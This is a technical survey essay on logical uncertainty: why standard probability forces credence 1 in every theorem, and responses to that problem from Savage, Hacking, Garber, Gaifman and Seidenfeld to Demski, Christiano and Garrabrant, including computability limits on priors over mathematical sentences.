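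## Why standard probability cannot express doubt about a theorem

The historian in the preface paradox can avoid contradiction by holding her beliefs in degrees. If she gives each of her thousand claims a credence of 0.995 and treats the possible errors as independent, then by the probability axioms her credence that the book contains at least one mistake is about 0.993. A person who is unsure of a theorem cannot express that doubt in the same way, because the axioms require a credence of exactly 1 in every theorem, including those whose proofs nobody has found.

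### Every theorem gets probability 1

In the standard theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, a *probability space* consists of a set Ω of possible states, a collection of subsets of Ω called *events*, and a function P that gives each event a number. The numbers are never negative, P(Ω) = 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of a sentence is the probability of the set of states in which it is true. A fair die has six states, for example, and "the die shows an even number" is true in three of them, so its probability is 1/2.

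A person who wants to give credences to sentences of arithmetic needs states that settle those sentences. If she accepts the axioms of arithmetic, each state must be a model of them. The obstacle then follows in three steps:

1. Let T be a theorem. By soundness, T is true in every model of the axioms.
2. The set of states in which T is true is therefore the whole of Ω.
3. So P(T) = P(Ω) = 1, and P(not T) = 0.

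If s = t is a theorem, then standard probability requires P(s = c) = P(t = c) for every value c, because s = c and t = c hold in exactly the same states. For example, let n be the number a fair die will show. The terms 1 + 2 + ... + n and n(n + 1)/2 are provably equal, and each has the value 10 only when n = 4, so both have the value 10 with probability 1/6. A person can be unsure how the die will land, but she must be certain that the two terms are equal. Likewise, anyone who is certain that f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a must be certain that f(a) = a, even if she has stopped one step short of deriving it.

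*Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, considers a way around this. Only sets of states that a reasoner can easily connect to the axioms would count as events. An unproved conjecture would then have no probability, only an upper and a lower bound. Shalizi doubts that this helps, because every remaining event has a probability of 0 or 1.

The idea also has a more basic problem. If the conjecture is in fact a theorem, the set of states in which it is true is Ω, and Ω is an event in every probability space. A probability space therefore cannot exclude a hard theorem and keep "it is raining or it is not", because both sentences describe the same set.

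An independent sentence is true in some models and false in others, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1. But as Shalizi points out, proving theorems would never change that probability, because learning something that already had probability 1 doesn't change any other probability. The standard theory therefore cannot describe mathematicians becoming more confident of a conjecture after proving a related result.

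### Bets that lose in every state

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept bets that are certain to lose. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in Cole's equality considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the equality is true, so she is willing to sell one. Because the equality is true in every possible state, she collects 50 cents, owes $1, and is certain to lose 50 cents. If she sold a ticket on heads at the same price, she would gain 50 cents whenever the coin had landed tails.

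A person can also lose money by giving different credences to the same claim about two provably equal terms. Let n be the number the die shows, and suppose she sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if 1 + 2 + ... + n = 10, and buys for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if n(n + 1)/2 = 10. If the die shows 4, the two payments cancel, and otherwise neither ticket pays, so she always loses 10 cents. Her opponent needs to know that the two terms are equal, but doesn't need to predict the die.

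That last requirement weakens the argument as a criticism of her reasoning. Someone who has looked under the cup can also take money from her without risk, and nobody calls her irrational for not having looked. Defenders of the axioms can reply that the person who looked has evidence she lacks, whereas the arithmetician uses only axioms that she accepts too. The difference is real, but she could use it only by doing the derivation, which might take a minute or several lifetimes. The sure loss therefore shows that her credences fall short of an ideal, but not that she should have spent her time differently.

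### Savage's remote digit

Leonard Savage, who helped base probability on rational choice, raised this problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He observed that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

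Suppose a person will win $1 if she correctly says whether a particular digit is odd or even, and a computing service offers to find the digit for 20 cents. A guess is worth 50 cents, while paying for the answer leaves her with 80 cents, so she should pay. If the service charged 60 cents, she should guess. This reasoning gives "the digit is odd" a credence of 0.5, but the probability axioms allow only 0 or 1. A person who obeyed them would already be certain of the answer, so she would pay nothing for it.

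The theory therefore cannot measure the value of a calculation to someone who has not done it. Savage's worry about paradox is also understandable, because deciding whether to calculate itself takes thought, and one could ask whether that thought was worth the effort.

### Hiding the question from the person who answers it

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane compared several responses to Savage's challenge. In one, the statistician I. J. Good imagined another statistician whose assistant asks her about a number q without telling her that q = 2/π. She can then have ordinary credences about q and revise them by random sampling.

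In an experiment due to the Comte de Buffon, a needle is dropped at random on a floor ruled with parallel lines one needle's length apart. The probability q that it crosses a line is 2/π, or about 0.6366. If the assistant drops the needle 10,000 times and reports 6,366 crossings, the sample mean is 0.6366 and a 95% interval for q runs from about 0.627 to 0.646. Anyone who knows that q = 2/π can then infer that π lies between about 3.10 and 3.19. Each further decimal place takes roughly a hundred times as many throws, and settling the sixth decimal digit with the same confidence would take more than 10^14 throws.

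Good's device gives the statistician coherent credences, but only about a number whose definition she has not been told. Once the assistant reveals that q = 2/π, every state in which q has another value contradicts the axioms. Her interval then shrinks to a point, whether or not she can calculate 2/π, so she cannot keep the credences that sampling gave her.

The device also keeps useful information from the statistician. Archimedes proved that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7, which puts q between 0.6363 and 0.6368. That interval is more than forty times narrower than the one from 10,000 throws, but she cannot use it unless the assistant passes it on without revealing where it came from. Good himself had shown in 1967 that, for a coherent person, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, so it is awkward if doubts about mathematics depend on withholding information.

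Random sampling is still useful in mathematics. Michael Rabin's test for primes picks random numbers and uses each to look for evidence that the number under test is composite. If it is composite, each pick fails to reveal this at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that 20 picks all fail is below one in a trillion. This probability describes the picks, which are random. Turning it into a credence that a particular number is prime requires a prior credence, which on the standard theory was already 0 or 1.

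### Hacking's personal possibility

The philosopher Ian Hacking offered a more direct answer in the same 1967 issue of *Philosophy of Science* as Savage's paper. He replaced logical possibility with *personal possibility*. A sentence is personally possible for someone if she does not know it is false. Her credences have to be coherent only with respect to what is personally possible for her, so a theorem needs a credence of 1 only if she knows it is true.

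For Hacking, a person can know some premises without knowing what follows from them, even in a single step. Someone who has stopped just before the last merge of the congruence closure trace may therefore assign a credence of 0.5 to f(a) = a. To keep some pressure on people to reason well, Hacking suggested testing them against an opponent who knows no more than they do. An opponent who has also stopped before the last merge cannot exploit that credence.

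Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that such a person counts as rational so long as she has not noticed any incoherence, however obvious it is. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Mattias Skipper and Bjerring agree with Hacking that the collapse argument leaves no closure condition safe. But they conclude that his theory leaves out people's ability to reason. It permits a credence of 0.5 in f(a) = a and cannot represent that one more step would settle the matter.

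### The problem of old evidence

Other philosophers met the same difficulty when studying science. In November 1915 Albert Einstein found that his new theory of gravity accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The result greatly increased his confidence in the theory. In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that, under the standard account of evidence, a fact that is already known cannot raise confidence in a theory.

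On that account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if P(h | e), the probability of h given e, is greater than P(h). Bayes' theorem says that

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

If old evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | h) = 1 for a new theory h. It follows that P(h | e) = P(h), so conditioning on e cannot raise the probability of h.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two problems. The first is why people today still regard Mercury's orbit as good evidence for Einstein's theory, although it no longer makes them more confident. Garber thinks one can explain this by asking how much the evidence would have raised their confidence if they had not known it. The second is why Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915, which a hypothetical rise cannot explain.

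Garber's explanation is that Einstein had known e, the observed drift in Mercury's orbit, for years, but then discovered that his theory implied it. If a scientist builds a hypothesis to account for some evidence, she knows from the start that it does, so its success gives her no new reason to believe it. A logically omniscient scientist is always in this position, because she sees every consequence of a hypothesis as soon as she considers it. The problem of old evidence is therefore a case of the problem of logical omniscience, and assuming omniscience also undermines standard probability's account of learning from observation.

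Garber also found it absurd that, under the standard theory, a person can be rational without knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but not without knowing the least prime number greater than one million.

### Implications as unanalysed sentences

One of the two ways Garber considered to represent the discovery that h implies e was Good's *evolving probabilities*, which change through thought alone. On this model, a person who discovers the implication sets P(e | h) to 1 and then restores coherence as well as she can, but there are many ways to do so. If she had a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", she could lower her credence in h to 0.3, raise her credence in "h and e" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. For old evidence, by contrast, the discovery changes nothing, because e is already certain and so P(e | h) was already 1.

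His own solution is to treat the discovery as one more piece of evidence. He adds "h implies e" to the language as an *atomic* sentence, which means the theory ignores its internal structure. Coherence then restricts it no more than it restricts "it is raining". A person can give it a credence of 0.4, and when she learns that it is true, she updates as usual by adopting her old credences conditional on it.

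Garber makes room for doubt about a theorem by changing what counts as a possible state. Probability theorists had often imagined a universal language of science, in which the states are logically possible worlds. Garber compares that project to building a scientific robot, and prefers to treat probability theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and a state is any assignment of true and false to those sentences. A person can therefore consider a state in which "h implies e" is false, even if it is true in every logically possible world.

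To make the new sentence behave like an implication, Garber adds one condition. Whenever "A implies B" and A are both true, B must be true with probability 1:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

He proves that this condition does not reintroduce omniscience. Some coherent credences satisfy it and give every sentence of the form "A implies B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, unless A is a tautology and B is a contradiction, in which case the value must be 0.

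The condition gives a sensible result for the equalities for f. Let A be "f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a" and let B be "f(a) = a". If a reasoner is certain of A, her credence in B must be at least as high as her credence that A implies B. For example, if she thinks it 70% likely that somebody could derive B from A, she must be at least 70% confident in B.

Garber gives a numerical example of old evidence, in which e is certain and the scientist divides her credence among four cases:

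| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

She starts with a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.4 in the implication. When she discovers the implication, she discards the right-hand column, and her credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proves that credences like these exist for any starting values strictly between 0 and 1, apart from some special cases, such as when e itself logically implies h.

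His proof shows that the discovery can support h, but coherence does not require it to. If the entries were 0.06 and 0.34 in the top row and 0.34 and 0.26 in the bottom row, both starting credences would still be 0.4, but the discovery would lower the credence in h to 0.15. Garber's extra condition does not rule this out, since it only requires e to be certain when h and the implication are true, and e is certain anyway. For the discovery to support h, the scientist must already have thought that h would be more credible if it explained the old evidence. Garber acknowledges that historians would need to check whether actual scientists had such credences. He expects the historical details to support him, but calls this only an intuition.

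Glymour accepted that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought the interesting work was to say what the connection is, and that degrees of belief contribute little to that. In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed more general versions of Garber's approach that cover theories which explain old evidence without strictly implying it. David Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that these versions are either unsound or under-motivated. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the approach and holds that classical probability theory can solve the problem without special sentences about implication.

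### What omniscience remains

Garber's reasoner still has to know every tautology formed from her sentences with "and", "or" and "not". The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* calls this *Boolean omniscience* and argues that it is all that probability theory requires. A poker player must be certain that the next card either will or will not be a heart, but does not need a credence in Fermat's Last Theorem.

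One commenter replied that if a language cannot express the theorem, the theorem has no probability in that language, so the language cannot represent anyone's doubt about it. Another pointed to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data so far. One possible program searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem and prints the data only if it finds one. Working out whether that program predicts the data requires working out whether the theorem is true, so prediction can require mathematical knowledge even if none of the predictor's sentences are about mathematics.

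Even Boolean omniscience is beyond any real person. Three atomic sentences give 8 states, but a hundred give 2^100, and no known method for checking whether a formula is a tautology always avoids going through a large share of them. Eells made this objection to Garber in 1985. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short because they lack time to reason, not because their language is small. Garber could answer that users of a hand-held calculator enter only a few sentences. But then the user keeps the problem small, and the theory itself sets no limit on how much logic she must know.

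Haim Gaifman developed a more flexible version in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He defines credences on *local algebras*, which are finite collections of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". A person's credences must respect the logical relations she can establish with the deductions available to her, and she can enlarge the collection as she thinks further. For Savage's digit, she might use ten sentences, one for each possible value, and know that exactly one is true. She can then coherently give each a credence of 0.1 and "the digit is odd" a credence of 0.5.

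Enlarging a local algebra can force credences to change. On an algebra that contains only f(a) = a and its negation, a credence of 0.5 in f(a) = a is coherent. If the reasoner adds the two accepted equalities and the five steps that lead from them to f(a) = a, only a credence of 1 is coherent. Conditional probabilities on the smaller algebra cannot account for this change, because that algebra does not contain the sentences she adds. Gaifman's approach describes the reasoner before and after the deduction, but it would need a further rule to govern how her credences change.

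### Accepting incoherence and measuring it

Garber worried that probability theory without coherence would be only an idealised psychology, without rules for how a rational person's credences should fit together at any given time. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane answer this by keeping the axioms as the standard and measuring how far a person departs from them. By this measure, someone who gives a theorem a credence of 0.5 is incoherent, but less so than someone who gives it 0.1.

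The size of a sure loss is not a suitable measure by itself, because anyone can make it a thousand times larger by trading a thousand tickets at the same price. Their *neutral rate* divides the loss by the total amount that the two sides could lose on the bet judged by its terms alone. If a person sells a $1 ticket on a theorem for 50 cents, she could lose 50 cents and so could the buyer. Her sure loss of 50 cents, divided by this total of $1, gives a rate of 0.5. More generally, if a ticket pays between $0 and $1 and its value X is the same amount c in every state, a person who prices it at P(X) has a neutral rate of

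|c − P(X)|.

Suppose the remote digit is 7, and a person gives each of the ten values a credence of 0.1. Her rate is 0.9 for "the digit is 7", 0.1 for "the digit is 3", and 0.5 for "the digit is odd". The overall rate for a set of prices is the highest rate an opponent can achieve by combining bets, and here it is 0.9.

An incoherent person still has to price new bets. She can do this as a coherent person would, by averaging the possible payments, weighted by her credence in each. Seidenfeld and his colleagues call this average a *pseudo-expectation*. Suppose a ticket pays, in dollars, the digit divided by nine. Its pseudo-expectation for her is 50 cents, although it is certain to pay about 78 cents because the digit is 7.

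Pricing bets on the digit in this way does not make her more incoherent. Let d be the actual digit, let pᵢ be her credence that the digit is i, with all ten adding to 1, and let bᵢ be what the ticket pays if the digit is i, which is always between 0 and 1. The ticket's value is b_d in every state, and

|b_d − (b₀p₀ + b₁p₁ + ... + b₉p₉)| ≤ 1 − p_d.

The inequality holds because only the wrong digits contribute to the difference. Their total credence is 1 − p_d, and each payment differs from b_d by at most 1. The right-hand side is the rate she already had for "the digit is d". She can follow the rule without knowing d. Other prices can raise her rate. For example, if she offered a ticket on "the digit is one of 0 to 9" for nothing, her rate would rise to 1.

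Pseudo-expectations also let us calculate how much an answer from the computing service is worth. A guess about whether the digit is odd has a pseudo-expectation of 50 cents, and the service's answer makes the $1 prize certain, so the answer is worth up to 50 cents. We can do this calculation without claiming that it is coherent. It does not resolve Savage's regress, because the calculation also takes time.

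The measure has a serious limitation in mathematics. For a sentence with a definite answer, the neutral rate is the distance between a person's credence and the truth, so she cannot find her own rate without solving the problem. The measure also does not distinguish careful reasoning from luck. Someone who correctly picks 7 because it is her favourite number and gives it a credence of 0.9 has a rate of 0.1, far lower than that of someone who spreads her credence evenly. A person can use the theory to avoid adding to her incoherence, but it gives her no reason to start from 0.1 for each digit.

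### Credences with a limited number of steps

Skipper and Bjerring also apply their step-counting logic of belief to credences. They assign a weight to each world a person considers, possible or impossible, and her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds whose lists of sentences contain it. When n steps of reasoning add sentences to an impossible world, the enlarged world keeps the same weight.

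They prove three results, each a version of a standard law with a limit on the reasoning:

- If B follows from A within n steps and her credence in A is x, then after some n steps of reasoning her credence in B can be at least x.
- If one can prove A from no premises within n steps, then after some n steps she can be certain of A.
- If B follows from A within n steps, then after some n steps she can be certain of B given A.

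Someone who is 70% confident that it is raining need not yet have any confidence that it is raining or snowing, but one step of reasoning can bring her to at least 70%. As the number of steps n grows, the results come closer to the standard laws of probability, provided that her inference rules are complete.

Without the standard laws, the textbook definition of the probability of A given B, P(A and B)/P(B), no longer makes sense, because an impossible world can contain both A and B without containing their conjunction. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the weight of the worlds that contain both sentences by the weight of those that contain B. Bayes' theorem still holds on this definition.

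The equalities for f show a benefit of the framework and a problem with it. Suppose a reasoner considers two worlds, each with weight 0.5. Both contain f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a, but one also contains f(a) = a and the other f(a) ≠ a. Her credence in f(a) = a is 0.5. After five steps, she can add f(a) = a to the second world, which already contains f(a) ≠ a. Her credence in f(a) = a then becomes 1, as it should.

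However, reasoning only adds sentences to worlds, so the second world still contains f(a) ≠ a. She is now certain that f(a) = a and yet has a credence of 0.5 that f(a) ≠ a. If her rules include the ordinary ones for "or", she can use that world's contradiction to derive any sentence within a few more steps, including that she will win a billion dollars, and give it a credence of at least 0.5. This is the same argument as the one about the digit of π, except that this reasoner has found the refutation. To avoid the result, the framework would need an operation that removes a world once its contradiction is found and redistributes its weight. The three results concern only how high a credence can rise, so they do not provide such an operation.

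Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raised a different objection in 2019, that the framework represents what a person can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a theory of what people can do limits what anyone may demand of them, if "ought" implies "can". They also cite Harman's warning about cluttering the mind, and doubt that a formal theory should prescribe which inferences a person makes, any more than which evidence she gathers. Their position is reasonable, but it leaves Savage's question of when thinking is worth the effort to some other theory.

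In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised much of this literature for modelling only the surface of the problem. His example is a chess player who knows how each piece can move, but needs someone to explain that her opponent can checkmate her. The explanation gives her no new information, but she had not put what she knew into a form she could act on. Schwarz argues that understanding such failures requires a model of how people store and retrieve information and how this affects their choices. Counting inference steps helps by separating what a person has derived from what she could derive. But it misses the chess player's problem because it treats every sentence on a world's list as equally available.

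## Probability distributions over mathematical sentences

Someone who has not worked out a remote digit of π needs a starting credence about its value, and neither Gaifman's local algebras nor a measure of incoherence supplies one. Several researchers have tried to define a single probability distribution over all the sentences of a formal language that would supply these starting credences. No program can calculate these distributions when the language and axioms include basic arithmetic, so their usefulness depends largely on how the available approximations behave.

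### Mixtures of complete theories

A theory is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. A language with three names, a, b and c, whose only basic sentences are equalities between two of the names, has five complete consistent theories, one for each way of grouping the names. A coherent distribution gives these theories weights that add up to 1. The probability of a = b is the total weight of the two theories that contain it, one where all three names are equal and one where only a and b are.

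In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) call a probability distribution over sentences coherent with respect to a theory T if it meets two conditions. It must assign probability 1 to every theorem of T, and if T proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every such distribution is a weighted mixture of the complete consistent theories that extend T.

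If a reasoner accepts a = b and b = c, only one of the five theories is still possible, and it contains a = c. Similarly, every complete consistent theory that extends the axioms of arithmetic contains Cole's equality, so the equality has probability 1 under any choice of weights. The weights affect only the probabilities of independent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as what a reasoner could know after thinking forever.

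### Why no program can calculate one

Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. Suppose a program could calculate, to any accuracy, the probability of every sentence under some distribution coherent with T. It could then build a complete theory:

1. List all the sentences of the language, and start with an empty stock.
2. Take the next sentence S, and let K be the conjunction of everything in the stock. The probabilities of "K and S" and "K and not S" add up to the probability of K, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive.
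3. Calculate both more and more accurately until one turns out to be positive. Add S or "not S" to the stock accordingly, and return to step 2.

The stock of sentences is always consistent with T, because any sentence T refutes has probability 0. It also eventually includes every sentence or its negation. The program would therefore list a complete consistent extension of T, which Gödel and Rosser proved no program can do.

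Some independent sentences may have probability 1, as all theorems do, so the fact that no program can separate theorems from all other sentences proves nothing by itself.

### Demski's random theories

In 2012 Abram Demski published a simple way to choose the weights. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* defines a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence at random, by a method that favours short sentences.
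2. Keep it if it is consistent with the axioms and with every sentence kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. A theorem always passes the test in step 2 and is eventually drawn, so its probability is 1. For any sentence, the process settles after finitely many draws whether the sentence or its negation belongs to the theory. Every sentence consistent with the axioms has a positive probability, because it might be drawn first.

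For the language with three names, suppose each draw is equally likely to be any of the three equalities or their negations. With probability 1/2 the first draw is an equality, say a = b. The other two equalities are then both true or both false, with equal chances, so all three names are equal with probability 1/4. Working through the other cases gives these weights:

| Theory | Weight |
|---|---|
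| All three names equal | 6/24 |
| Only a = b | 5/24 |
| Only a = c | 5/24 |
| Only b = c | 5/24 |
| All three names different | 3/24 |

The probability of a = b is therefore 11/24. It is slightly below 1/2 because a = b follows only from a = c and b = c, whereas a ≠ b follows either from a = c and b ≠ c or from a ≠ c and b = c. If the reasoner learns that b = c, the probability of a = b rises to 6/11.

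Step 2 is easy for three names, but in arithmetic it needs unlimited computation, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time after each draw and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. Each run ends when the sentence of interest or its negation appears, and the next run allows more time for each search. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so runs that overlook one become rarer, and the share of runs that end with the sentence approaches its true probability. However, no program can calculate in general how many runs are enough, because it could then also calculate the distribution, which is uncomputable.

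Cutting the search short can leave theorems uncertain. Demski notes that when the proof of a sentence is too long to find in the available time, the approximation treats the sentence exactly like an unprovable one and judges it by how well it fits the evidence. A general law can then become more probable as more of its instances turn out to be true, even if a long proof of the law exists. Demski adds that he cannot make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

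Garrabrant and colleagues object that converging to a coherent distribution is too weak a requirement. A program could give every true claim about a computation a probability of 0.01 until it had run the computation, and then raise it to 1. Its estimates would converge correctly, but they would be useless to anyone who needed them before the computation finished. Requiring certainty about every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols does not solve this, because the program could still give absurd probabilities to theorems with longer proofs.

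### Confirming general laws

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, looked for distributions under which a reasoner can become confident of a general law by checking cases. They use higher-order logic, which can also make statements about functions of functions, and they impose two conditions:

- The *Gaifman condition*: the probability that everything has a property is the limit of the probability that the first n objects on a list of all named objects have it.
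- The *Cournot condition*: a sentence has positive probability if it is true in some model where any two different functions that the language can name give different results for some input that it can also name.

They prove that distributions satisfying both conditions exist if the language has a countable alphabet. They also prove that these are exactly the distributions under which the probability of every general law that is true in such a model approaches 1 as the reasoner verifies its instances one by one. The reason is a short calculation. Since a law implies its instances,

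P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

Suppose the law has a prior probability of 0.01. If the prior probability that its first n instances all hold also falls towards 0.01, the reasoner's confidence in the law approaches 1 as she checks more instances. If that probability levels off at 0.02, her confidence never exceeds 50%, however many she checks. Demski acknowledges that his prior does not guarantee convergence to 1, because it gives some weight to theories in which a law holds for every object with a name but fails for one without a name. First-order logic allows such theories.

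Hutter and colleagues also consider a person who already has credences in some sentences. They show when she can extend these credences to every sentence of the language, and suggest choosing the extension that adds the least information to a given starting distribution.

In arithmetic, however, the Gaifman condition requires more than logical omniscience. A coherent reasoner who accepts the usual axioms is certain of every true equality between closed terms. Because every number has a numeral, the Gaifman condition then makes her certain of every general law whose instances are all true equalities, and the argument extends step by step to every true sentence of arithmetic. She would know whether an odd perfect number exists even if the axioms left the question open. A program can approach Demski's distribution, but no program's estimates can converge to hers, because no program can settle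 the truth of every arithmetical sentence, even if it can revise each answer any finite number of times.

### Christiano's finite stock

Paul Christiano tried to make the calculation feasible by relaxing the demand for consistency. *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes his proposal as a "tractable algorithm" for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what people observe. On this view, physical observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For example, a calculator's display can support a claim about the product of two numbers.

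Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes related work by Christiano and others at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The reasoner keeps a finite stock of sentences that includes the negation of each member, and her credences must satisfy three conditions:

- The sentence "true" has probability 1.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), if the stock contains all these sentences.
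- Two equivalent sentences have the same probability if a proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in the stock.

Unlike one of Gaifman's local algebras, this stock need not contain every combination of its sentences, so the reasoner does not have to recognise every tautology. She may also doubt any theorem whose proof requires sentences outside the stock, and the conditions don't ensure that her credence in it is sensible until the stock includes its proof. Many sets of credences satisfy the conditions, and Christiano suggested choosing one by maximising a quantity like entropy, which favours spreading credence evenly.

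Daniel Huang's later paper *On Learning to Prove* (2019) deliberately keeps impossible cases in the distribution. It assigns probabilities to Hintikka's *constituents*, which are mutually exclusive descriptions of how a fixed number of objects are related. Some constituents contain hidden contradictions, so logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities until the reasoner finds the contradictions. Huang's *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) gives a formula for the number of constituents. For a language with a single two-place relation, the formula gives 4 constituents that involve one object and 2^512 that involve two.

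### When 90% of cases have a property

Participants in the 2013 workshop wanted a prior to match known frequencies. If 90% of the sentences in a sequence are true, each should have a probability of about 0.9 unless logical constraints require a different value. Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior does not appear to meet this condition.

In Hahn's example, F is a property that no axiom mentions, so F(0), F(1), F(2), ... are logically unrelated. The random process is as likely to draw "not F(n)" as F(n). The reasoner then accepts that exactly 90% of *all* the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have the property, which is a stronger assumption than that 90% of a sample have it.

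The process continues to decide each case as if by tossing a fair coin. After about 2 × 10^99 decisions it has used up the 10^99 exceptions allowed, so it must keep F(n) for each of the remaining 8 × 10^99 numbers. The average probability of F(n) is 0.9, as it should be. But the process tends to draw short sentences first, so F(n) has a probability of only about 0.5 when n has a short description. Some numbers with short descriptions are very large, such as the remainder when 7^(7^(7^7)) × π, rounded down, is divided by 10^100.

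For example, suppose exactly nine of ten numbers have the property and the process decides the cases in a fixed order. The first number has the property with probability 0.5, the second with 0.75, and the third with 0.875, rising to 0.998 for each of the last two. These ten probabilities also average 0.9.

The frequency has almost no effect on the probability for the simplest numbers, which would stay at about 0.5 if 90% were changed to 99.9%. The reasoner has no information about F that would justify expecting exceptions at simple numbers, although exceptions in mathematics do sometimes occur there (2 is the only even prime).

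Hahn's calculation considers only draws of the individual sentences, but Demski's process can also draw general laws. The accepted frequency rules out "F fails for every even number" but not "F holds for every even number". This should push the probabilities above 0.5, by an amount that Hahn does not estimate. The workshop's most promising remedy was to accept instead that a case has the property with probability 0.9 when it is drawn at random with the process's own bias toward short sentences, but the language has no way to refer to that bias.

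### Proofs chosen to mislead

Another failure concerns how credences change when a reasoner learns new theorems. Demski later showed that someone who supplies only correct proofs can drive some reasoners' credences up and down forever. The result applies to an independent sentence A and a reasoner who meets these conditions:

- A program can calculate her credences exactly, as fractions.
- Her credences obey the probability rules for "and", "or" and "not".
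- She gives a positive credence to every sentence that the axioms do not refute.
- When she sees a proof of a sentence, she conditions on that sentence.

For any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, no program can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence the theory refutes. If the reasoner's credence given A were above 1/2 for every sentence that follows from the axioms and A, it would be below 1/2 for every sentence they refute, and comparing her credences with 1/2 would give such a program. So some sentence B follows from the axioms and A, but her credence in B given A is at most 1/2.

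The supplier searches for such a B and shows her a proof of "A implies B". When she conditions on this implication, she eliminates the case "A and not B", which accounted for at least half of her credence in A. Her odds on A therefore fall by at least half. If she starts at 1/2, her credence is at most 1/3 after one proof, 1/5 after two, and 1/9 after three. The supplier can raise her credence in A again with proofs of the form "not A implies C". She still meets all four conditions after each proof, so the supplier can continue indefinitely.

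Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem, and Demski described this prior in 2018. Eisenstat's reasoner treats each sentence she sees as the next draw from a fixed random process. The process can draw any sentence that does not contradict the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and a program can always check for such a contradiction in finite time. Her credence in A is the chance that the process will eventually draw A. When she sees a proof of "A implies B", she conditions on this sentence having come next, which is more specific than its being true.

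Her credences converge whatever order the supplier chooses, provided that every sentence has a positive chance of being drawn and that the supplied sentences never contradict one another by those rules. This is because each new sentence can only rule out draws, and it rules them out permanently, so the total chance of the draws ruled out rises towards a limit. If she eventually sees every theorem, her credences converge to a coherent distribution.

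The supplier can still change her credences for a while, and no program can calculate in general when they have settled. Eisenstat's prior also does not help with the 90% case, because its random process still tends to settle some sentences long before others.

### Asking harder questions

Scott Garrabrant's forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) argues that earlier approaches all kept some form of logical omniscience. Some researchers assumed full omniscience and assigned probabilities only to independent sentences. Others assumed it within a finite set of sentences or rules. Still others tried to work out what would be true if a false mathematical claim were true, so that they could assign probabilities to impossible worlds. Garrabrant sees a good reason for assuming omniscience, since it makes a reasoner predictable enough to prove theorems about.

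Garrabrant's alternative is to let a program run forever and ask whether its probabilities eventually become good. This test is too easy for a single provable sentence, because any program that searches all proofs will pass it. He therefore gives the program harder questions as it gets more time, and judges its answers to the whole sequence.

*Inductive Coherence* applies this idea to logical relations. Suppose a program can quickly list pairs of provably equivalent sentences, but the proofs of equivalence soon become far too long to find. The nth pair might say that a program and a faster version of it both print 0 when given the input n. At stage n of her reasoning, an *inductively coherent* reasoner assigns probabilities to the two sentences in the nth pair, and these two probabilities must get closer and closer together as n grows. She comes to treat provably equal outputs alike before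 she can prove them equal. Garrabrant and colleagues achieve this with a variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs and keeps or discards each program's list of sentences as a whole. However, a single stage may take exponential time or longer.

Frequencies need a separate test. Under *Benford's law*, about 30.1% of the numbers in many collections, a proportion of log₁₀ 2, begin with the digit 1. Powers of 2 follow this pattern because exactly one power with each number of digits begins with 1. The hundred powers from 2^0 to 2^99 have between 1 and 30 digits, so 30 of them begin with 1.

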